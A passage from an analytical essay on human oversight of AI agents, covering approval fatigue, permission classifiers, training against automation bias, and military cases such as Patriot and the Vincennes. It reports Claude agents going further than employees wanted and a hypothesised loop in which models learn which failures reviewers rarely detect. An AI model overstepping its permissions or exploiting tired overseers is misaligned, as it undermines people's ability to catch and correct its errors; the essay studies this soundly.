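| Anthropic's classifier | 89% | 11 |

Over 250 working days, inattentive users would approve 15,000 more harmful actions than careful users. Most of these would do limited damage, such as deleting a few days' work, but one might involve the dosing table. Each user sees a harmful request only about once every ten working days, after some 2,000 harmless ones, so staying careful would take unusual discipline.

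In Anthropic's study, the classifier and the testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. The classifier caught nearly every command that the testers caught, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that it let through.

People could still be useful where the classifier is weak. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asked an agent to "clean up" a project knows whether she meant it to delete anything, and can say so if she is asked clearly. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

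### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these problems get worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents. A user who delegates her work gets less practice at it, so she becomes less able to tell when the agent has done it badly.

The claim covers both tiredness during a session and loss of skill over months or years. Anthropic's falling refusal rate is good evidence of tiredness. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking reliance on AI to weaker critical thinking, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed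 its tests.

Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, which is somewhat different from supervising an agent. A developer who takes shortcuts may still be able to check properly. Coding agents are also too new for anyone to have followed their supervisors for a decade. The long-term claim therefore depends heavily on the analogy with plant operators and pilots. The analogy is plausible, but nobody has measured how fast people lose the skill of reviewing code.

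Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that they consider possible but do not claim to have observed. It would concern makers as well as users, because makers train models partly on human approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which will make the next users even less careful. A model might also learn which failures people rarely detect.

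They answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they unfold, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's figures on experienced users suggest that people do adapt, though partly by approving less.

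Better explanations and records of what the agent did will not solve the problem on their own. Mitchell and colleagues consider them necessary, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and can make people trust the agent too much. An interface also cannot reduce a reviewer's workload or change the targets her manager sets.

The last objection is that developers will align AI so well that nobody needs to oversee it. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on users' preferences would depend on the same approvals that fatigue has made unreliable. This seems right, but developers could remove most approvals without perfect alignment if they had a classifier that judged actions better than a tired person does. Anthropic's results suggest that they already have one for routine commands. Users would be spared the tedium, but they would lose practice and see only the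 rare cases that the software couldn't settle, a problem like the one Bainbridge described.

### Which repairs have evidence behind them

The obvious remedy is to ask people less often and about more important things. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that safety is highest when the software refers only some of the risky actions to her. This finding comes from a model rather than from observing real reviewers. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they give larger choices more thought. However, they may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

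In the example of the thousand reviewers, suppose software automatically approves 95% of requests, including 10 of the 100 harmful ones. Each reviewer then sees 10 requests a day instead of 200. If reviewers stop 90% of the 90 harmful requests that still reach them, the total number of harmful requests approved falls from 70 to 19. If they still stop only 30%, the total rises to 73. The benefit depends on whether people review more carefully when they have fewer requests, which neither the model nor Anthropic's study tested on real reviewers.

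Makers could limit approval prompts to irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its business customers and other developers were irreversible. At that rate, each user in the example would see fewer than two prompts per day. However, this rule could miss a series of harmless-looking steps that add up to a harmful result.

More informative prompts may help people reject unsafe requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports that participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% when they also saw a log of what had happened so far, and 24.2% when the prompt arranged the same facts around their consequences. Most of the improvement came from the added information, and the further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance. Participants also became slightly more likely to refuse legitimate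 requests.

In the first randomised sample of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who answered prompts instead. Only 16 participants in that sample wrote rules, but the result was similar when more participants did, so writing good permissions appears to be a job for specialists.

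Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that it can't sway them. They cite early evidence from other kinds of AI assistance that people tend to dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Bainbridge reported a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. Judging first could suit a pharmacist working out one unusual dose, but it would be unworkable for someone reviewing 200 commands a day.

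An employer can also plant known errors among the real requests and see who catches them. Anthropic's study did this once per tester, which shows that the method can measure attention but not that it improves it. Measurement alone would be useful, because real harmful requests are too rare to distinguish careful reviewers from inattentive ones. With one planted error a day, a careful reviewer from the example would miss about 2 in a 20-day month and an inattentive one about 14. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Employers might avoid this by telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

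Breaks and rotation should help with fatigue, but Anthropic's figures suggest that even if a break fully restored the testers' attention, they would still refuse only about 17% of dangerous commands. Employers also need to give reviewers a manageable task. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on those cases. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-assisted hiring, offers early evidence that employers need to address both how the software is designed and how the work is organised.

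None of these measures preserves the skill a reviewer needs when a request is both important and difficult. Bainbridge recommended that operators maintain their skills by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator where this was impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might require the greatest investment in training.

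## What training changes in people who use AI

The regular practice that Bainbridge recommended is only one of several things that employers call "training". The second pharmacist, who has to approve the agent's dosing tables, might get any of these:

| Training | What the pharmacist does | What it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about AI | Hears a talk on how language models work and why they make mistakes | What she expects of the tool |
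| Practice with the tool | Spends an afternoon converting tables with the agent | How well she can use it |
| Practice on the tool's errors | Checks tables in which a trainer has hidden wrong doses | How thoroughly she checks, and which errors she can recognise |
| Drilled procedure | Rehearses recalculating five doses by hand before each approval until it is a habit | What she does when she is tired or hurried |

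Real courses often mix these. For example, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a 2026 pilot for second-year medical students, combined a lecture on what AI can and can't do with a chatbot exercise. The differences still matter, because a hospital can easily buy only the lecture and assume that its staff will catch errors. Ordinary practice with a reliable tool may even make staff less careful, as Bainbridge warned.

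### Does knowing about AI make people more careful?

People who know a little about AI may rely on it more than people who know nothing about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for this pattern among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's AI background using a short quiz and questions about programming, use of AI products and how much the person had heard about AI.

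People with the lowest background score had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% at the highest score. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The chance varied most with familiarity, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, rising from 19% to 29% and then falling to 22%.

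The evidence for the fall is weaker than these figures suggest. If b is the background score, the fitted curve is

log-odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b²

where the constant stands for everything else about the person and the round. The curve peaks at b = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Starting from 20%, it gets down to 16% only at a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary of the data was 0.86, where the curve gives about 19%. Three-quarters of the scores were below about 0.31. The raw rates, without the statistical adjustments, peak earlier, near the average score of 0.22. So there probably is a decline somewhere, but an employer couldn't use this curve to work out how much teaching would get staff past the peak.

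The experiment also counted every change of answer, including changes made after good advice, so it measured reliance rather than over-reliance. Participants' backgrounds weren't randomly assigned, and people who follow AI news may have trusted AI before they started reading about it. The result is a reason to be wary of short courses that only make people feel familiar with AI, but it doesn't show what effect any course would have.

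### The West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. All West Point cadets learn military decision-making and some AI fundamentals. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had some university education.

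Everyone first had five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and feedback on each answer. In the ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge the aircraft by its wings and tail, and in the harder rounds one of the three identifying features was hidden. The adviser's label described it either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
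|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, main comparison | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Main comparison, thoroughly tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Main comparison, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds (estimated) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The top two rows seem to contradict each other. The higher figures cover only those of the ten rounds that included advice. Kahn and colleagues don't state what the lower figures are a share of. Counting the rounds without advice as unchanged answers would reduce the higher figures only to about 12% and 20%, so it can't explain the difference. The lower figures are roughly half the higher ones, so they may count only changes towards wrong advice, but this is a guess. By either set of figures, the cadets changed their answers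 around 40% less often.

The row on wrong advice is the most useful for safety. It covers easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to reject the advice. The paper also reports rates of 3.9% and 9.0% for the same mistake, apparently as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The cadets made only 20 such mistakes in total, so their rate is uncertain, but the gap between the groups is too wide to be explained by chance.

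Cadets also responded to the label, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while the label made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, and it was a reasonable response to what the cadets had been told. But the experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, whatever the label said, so paying attention to the label didn't make anyone more accurate. Outside a laboratory, relying on the label helps only if it is accurate, and a supplier may exaggerate how well it has tested a product.

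The paper reports that the two groups were about equally likely to reject correct advice, at 44.4% and 45.1%. This similarity probably means very little. If about half the advice was correct, those percentages imply that both groups rejected about 90% of the correct advice, which is plausible only if the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

It is hard to say how much of the cadets' advantage came from training. West Point selects its students, so they may have differed from the public before they were trained. Only 45% of the cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit, and they may have tried harder than the public did. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many young people had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft takes no knowledge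 of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much in three years. The first point is fair, but the comparison depends on how much people trusted the adviser, and that could have changed a lot.

 

The two groups also differed in skill. Even with clear pictures and unlimited time, the public scored 52% in practice, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Somebody who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% still differ after adjustment for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

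In the same model, a person's AI background had no detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice, so there is little support for the idea that AI education made the difference. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, almost exactly where the curve from the earlier survey peaks, although the two studies calculated the score slightly differently. Skill at the task, general military training, selection and effort are all possible explanations. The results are encouraging about the cadets, but they don't show which part of the cadets' education another organisation should copy.

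### Physicians who have taken an AI course

Access to a capable AI model doesn't necessarily improve people's work. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model, while the rest used conventional resources. Access made no significant difference to their diagnostic reasoning. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so physicians with access could have gained more from it, at least on written cases.

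*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran with 60 licensed physicians between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers first gave all the physicians AI training that specifically covered language models. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, the registration of a trial with a matching design, describes a comparison between trained doctors using ChatGPT-4o alongside standard resources and trained doctors using standard resources alone.

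This design measures the effect of AI access on trained doctors, but it can't measure the effect of the course because no group had the AI without the course. Comparing the results with those of Goh and colleagues wouldn't isolate the course's effect either, since the doctors and the circumstances differed in too many other ways.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports another Pakistani trial, which tested the danger more directly by comparing trained physicians who received erroneous recommendations with others who received error-free ones. Using the model was voluntary, so a physician who distrusted it could ignore it. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

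*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary by the Saudi university KAUST of a talk on four such studies, reports that diagnostic accuracy improved significantly but physicians remain vulnerable to automation bias when the model errs. A course can therefore raise doctors' average accuracy and still leave them prone to following the model's mistakes. It is unknown whether untrained doctors would have been more prone to this, because the trial that tested wrong advice had no untrained group.

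### Letting the tool fail during training

Telling people that a tool can fail has much less effect than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared the two approaches in a study of 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid raised an alarm, identified the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also failed during practice, missing two of ten faults.

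In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% (about 8 of 10) failed to notice it before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% (about 2 of 11) of those who had encountered missed faults during practice. With so few students, the size of the effect is very uncertain, though chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

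When the aid missed another fault later in the same session, the gap had almost closed, at 22% against 18%. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned during practice. An employer could reasonably let people learn this way where a first failure does little harm, but when a dosing table goes to 300 hospitals, people have to catch the first failure.

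In the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, and practice with missed alarms made no difference. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked diagnoses more carefully but were no more alert to missing alarms. Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this, since people who distrust only the faulty function can keep using the rest. But it also means that training has to cover every way the tool can fail. That is feasible for an aid with two functions but much harder for an AI agent, because nobody has fully listed the ways it can fail, and they may change with the next model.

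*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used the same simulation to study wrong diagnoses with 88 students. Of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail, 9 followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. Some of these students then went through 20 correct diagnoses, over about two hours, before the final failure. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered, but they kept checking more of the relevant readings than students who had not seen a failure (97.4% against 92.0%).

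Checking was not always enough. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to reject it, and 4 of those seem to have looked without taking in what they saw. Drilled procedures could have the same problem, because a person can learn to go through a check so smoothly that she stops thinking about it, though none of these experiments tested drills separately. A drill that makes the pharmacist work out a dose herself is probably safer than one that makes her open the table and look, because she can't work out the number absent-mindedly.

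The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, since some people followed wrong advice even after experiencing a failure. They don't support the stronger claim that training is useless. A fall from 9 mistakes to 2 would be valuable in a hospital if the improvement lasted.

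### What happens across a whole workforce

Unlike students in a paid experiment, employees have other work to do, and many treat training as an interruption. The best measure of how this affects security training comes from phishing, in which an attacker emails people to trick them into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, for eight months in 2023. The hospital system randomly divided them into five groups and sent them ten different fake phishing messages. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or about that message. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page.

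Training cut the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of message mattered far more, since some messages fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others more than 30%. Staff also had to complete a general security course every year, but how recently they had taken it was unrelated to whether they clicked.

One reason is that few people took in the lesson. Only those who clicked saw the training page, a median of 10% of staff per exercise. More than half of the visits to the page ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later message. That is more promising, but people who finish a voluntary exercise may already be more careful, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether the rest would benefit if they were required to finish it.

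Even a 19% reduction helps little where one mistake is enough to cause the harm. If an attacker writes to 20 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Cutting each person's chance by 19%, to 8.1%, lowers it only to about 82%. Training helps more where damage grows with the number of mistakes, as with mistyped invoices. Many routes to a catastrophe look more like the phishing case, because a single bad approval in a large organisation can cause one.

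Other evidence on phishing is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which people who received training after clicking later did worse than people who received none. In a smaller follow-up, trained employees did no better than employees who only got emails warning them of the consequences of failing again, which suggests that the reminder matters more than the content of the training. However, a study of 7,089 Korean organisations found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on training. This is only a correlation, and organisations that invest in training probably invest in other protections too.

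Phishing training is an imperfect guide to training people to supervise AI. A phishing message is designed to deceive and arrives among dozens of ordinary emails, whereas a pharmacist who opens an approval request knows she is supposed to check something. She may also care more about a wrong dose than about a suspicious link. But if most staff close a training page within seconds, its content hardly matters, and they probably wouldn't read an AI course delivered the same way either.

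### Rare and severe failures

Training to prevent a catastrophe has to prepare people for a failure that most of them never encounter. Slides published by the National Academies illustrate this with an automation failure that occurs 0.1% of the time in the population and never for the typical individual user. None of the training experiments above tested a failure nearly that rare. In the spacecraft simulation, the aid failed after 5 to 20 correct diagnoses. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues likewise studied the first failure after repeated exposure to automation that worked, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Such experiments capture surprise reasonably well, but they can't show what people do after years without a failure.

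Trainees won't get the missing experience from ordinary practice. At the rates in the thousand-reviewer example, a trainee would need about six weeks of full-time work to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful request, and she might well approve it without noticing. Trainers therefore have to think up failures and plant them.

The lesson would also have to last. The spacecraft experiments tested people within hours of the failures they had experienced. Ho and colleagues review studies of security courses in which scores on knowledge tests fell back to their earlier level within four or five months, and in one case within a month. Practised skills may fade more slowly than facts people have read, but these studies give no reason to expect one session to protect anybody for years. An employer who relies on such training should plan to repeat it several times a year.

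Severity is harder still to test, because nobody can ethically put hundreds of lives at stake in an experiment. Real danger might make people more careful, as Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. But distrusting the software isn't always safer. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 although, as Kahn and colleagues recount, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected the computer's answer under extreme stress, so training that only taught people to distrust software would not have saved the aircraft.

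## How doctrine and organisations shape the use of automation

The crew of the Vincennes rejected accurate information from a computer, while American soldiers in Iraq fifteen years later trusted inaccurate information and killed three allied airmen with their missiles. The two crews had similar machines but different doctrine. Doctrine is a military organisation's official guidance on how to fight, and it is one way an organisation shapes how its members use automation.

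### Similar machines with different defaults

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both follow aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptor missiles towards them. Operators call each object on the radar a track. To judge whether a track is hostile, they use its speed, its location and an electronic query known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer. Kahn and colleagues show that the two systems offer nearly the same choices:

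| What the computer does | AEGIS | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the track; a person labels it | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile | IFF and identification doctrines | Automatic identification |
| Picks out threats; a person decides whether to fire | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement |

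The difference between the last two rows is that, if nobody acts, the missile launches in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to decide. The Army's training also emphasised rote drills over judgement. The Navy preferred people to decide. Several qualified sailors worked to identify each track, even when AEGIS was in an autonomous mode, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty.

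The Navy's approach was less cautious than it sounds. A person made the decision, but under the same manual, crews were to assume that a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and had no correct IFF response. An organisation that requires a human decision also has to settle what that person should do when unsure.

### How automatic mode became normal

The Army had started with the opposite default, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Patriot's engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the Army could accept a high risk of shooting at the wrong thing. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in more crowded and ambiguous skies, and early studies found that its automatic mode handled unusual situations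 badly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use that mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that were too fast for Patriot's semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was very pleased with Patriot, although scientists disputed how well it had worked against the Scuds. There were also anecdotal reports that it had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about over-reliance on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. The Army then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

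The Army based its confidence on the wrong kind of evidence. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been little help in estimating how often the computer would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado. Ding (2024) reports in *Machine Failing* that testers had already found that Patriot could confuse aircraft with these missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training.

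Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any shot, so they had crews put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor shot it down, killing the pilot.

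The standby rule was meant as a safeguard, but it caused the batteries to fire when the director ordered them to prepare. According to Hawley, the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The pilot might have been saved by more practice with the new arrangement, or by a screen that warned the director what "ready" would do.

Requiring a person's approval would not have been enough by itself. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing on a misidentified track. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

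After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. The rule made pilots safer but left troops on the ground less protected, because a ballistic missile can hit before a unit gets permission to fire. Hawley considers it lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept.

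### What the Vincennes crew could see

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels near the Strait of Hormuz. Intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. About four minutes after Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on the radar, the crew decided to fire. Their missiles killed all 290 people on board.

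The crew had reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacking fighter might, when it was climbing. The official inquiry found that AEGIS had supplied accurate data. Kahn and colleagues report that the system identified the aircraft as civilian, but Ding mentions only correct altitude readings. Both accounts suggest human error rather than a fault in AEGIS.

Ding argues that this is too simple. The AEGIS display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An operator had to work that out during a battle by comparing altitudes from different moments in his head, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such systems. He recalls screaming at his boss in the 1970s over whether to add an indicator, but RCA left it out.

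There may also have been a mix-up over track numbers. In one unproven reconstruction, AEGIS automatically replaced the airliner's number, 4474, with one that another American ship had assigned, and 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anybody who then asked about 4474 would have heard about an aircraft that really was descending. Alternatively, somebody may have misread the airliner's shrinking distance as its altitude.

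If the track-number account is right, the computer gave accurate data about the wrong aircraft, and training the crew to trust it more would not have helped. A crew with more experience of AEGIS might have noticed that the number had changed. An alert on the screen would have been more dependable, because nobody would have had to remember a rare quirk during a gun battle.

### Doctrine or software development?

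Kahn and colleagues conclude from the two systems that an organisation's doctrine, training and procedures can build in automation bias or reduce it. Ding traces the accidents further, to how the armed forces buy software. They have usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor builds the software, and users test it near the end, when most changes are too expensive. Jaffe says the Navy reviewed the specification for AEGIS in one meeting of a few hours.

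Operators under this system can discover serious faults and still be unable to get them fixed. Patriot's problems with identification friend or foe (IFF) had surfaced in training exercises before 2003, and the Defense Science Board, an official review panel, said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed them. AEGIS testing was unrealistic. Congress's auditors reported that crews could roughly predict when and where the test threats would appear. The auditors did their interviews before the Vincennes shootdown, so hindsight is unlikely to have shaped that finding.

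Ding's clearest example is another Patriot failure. In the last days of the Gulf War, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot failed to intercept it because a timing error made its tracking less accurate the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Crews could not have found the fault by watching the screen more closely, but a clear order to restart the computer regularly would have prevented the failure. A human safeguard could therefore have worked if the specialists had known how crews used the machine.

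The comparison of Patriot with AEGIS can't show which explanation matters more, because it covers only two systems and a few accidents, and the services also differed in their missions, crews and circumstances. The system with the more human-centred doctrine was involved in almost a hundred times as many deaths, but mainly because an airliner carries more people than a fighter. The comparison does show that two organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, but not whose way was safer.

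To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to change the doctrine and the software independently. They could randomly assign trained crews to four versions of the same simulated battle:

| | Original display | Display redesigned with operators |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fires unless somebody stops it | Group A | Group B |
| Somebody must approve each shot | Group C | Group D |

Groups C and D should make fewer mistakes than A and B if doctrine matters most, and B and D should make fewer than A and C if design matters most. Giving half of each group extra training would test Ding's claim that even well-trained crews could have struggled with the original AEGIS display. The researchers would also need to count the real threats that each group failed to stop, because a crew could avoid hitting friendly aircraft by never firing.

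After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the computer's identifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. But he also says that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, so these mistakes are only weak evidence that training can't compensate for the design.

Poor design and poor training can also contribute to the same accident. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Its new touch-screen controls had confused the crew about who was steering. The captain routinely ran the system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards, partly because he did not understand its automated functions. The Navy's human-factors specialists had played no part in modernising the system. The poor design encouraged a dangerous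 habit, and insufficient training worsened the effects of both.

Ding presents software development as an earlier cause that can act through the later ones, and Hawley blames doctrine, training and procurement together. Treating these causes as connected seems the most reasonable reading of the Patriot cases. A hospital that buys an AI agent should therefore have pharmacists try the approval screen before the design is final, and it still has to decide what happens when a pharmacist is unsure.

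### Are such accidents inevitable?

The dispute over military software is part of an older argument about whether any organisation can run dangerous technology safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next and leaves operators little time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

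The two properties call for opposite kinds of management. People in a tightly coupled system must follow central instructions because there is no time for debate, while the person on the spot in a complex system needs freedom to respond to what the instructions did not cover. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both. The F/A-18 shootdown fits his theory well, because it required a combination of a false track, a new standby rule, a forgotten mode and an aircraft in the wrong place. The Tornado shootdown fits less well, since testers had already found the fault.

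Other researchers studied organisations that seemed to manage very well, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control centres, and called them high-reliability organisations. Staff in these organisations look for small signs of trouble, report mistakes, and let the most knowledgeable person take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank. Hawley says that Patriot units did not meet this standard, partly because the Army moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

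This school's evidence is weakened by how researchers chose their cases. They picked organisations with good records, so they could not easily tell skill from luck, or know whether less successful organisations had the same habits. Ding adds that many of the military operations they studied took place outside combat, where safety conflicted less with other goals.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls in the records and concluded that they supported Perrow's theory better, even though the United States had gone through the Cold War without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war, which had seemed to support the high-reliability school.

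In one of his cases, a safeguard against false alarms could have caused one. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, commanders might have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft together, which would have looked very much like an attack.

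People caught every one of these errors in time, but this is weak evidence for the high-reliability view because an accidental nuclear war would be a rare event. If the chance of one had been 1% a year, there would still have been a 64% chance of getting through 45 years without one. Sagan's close calls are more informative, though it is hard to tell how close some of them came to war.

### Drift towards the limit

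A careful organisation can become less careful without anyone deciding that it should. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how this happens in a 1997 paper on risk management. Managers want to save money and staff want to save effort, and both pressures move everyday work towards the limit of what is safe. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but their effect mostly ends when they do. Because nobody knows exactly where the limit is, people may find out only after they have crossed it.

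Suppose the second pharmacist must recalculate a few doses before approving each table, but one busy afternoon she skips the check and nothing goes wrong. If she approves 20 tables a day and 1 in 2,000 contains a dangerous error, she could keep skipping it for about 100 working days, on average, before a table with such an error reached her. By then her colleagues may have copied her, and her manager may have planned the rota around the time she saves.

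Additional safeguards can hide this process. If the software also blocks very large doses, a missed check is even less likely to have visible consequences, so the pharmacist has even less reason to start checking again. Rasmussen warned that in a system with several layers of protection, each layer can decay unnoticed because the others still work. Patriot's change from discouraging automatic mode to making it the default looks like drift on a larger scale. So does the broad permission behind Amazon's Kiro outage.

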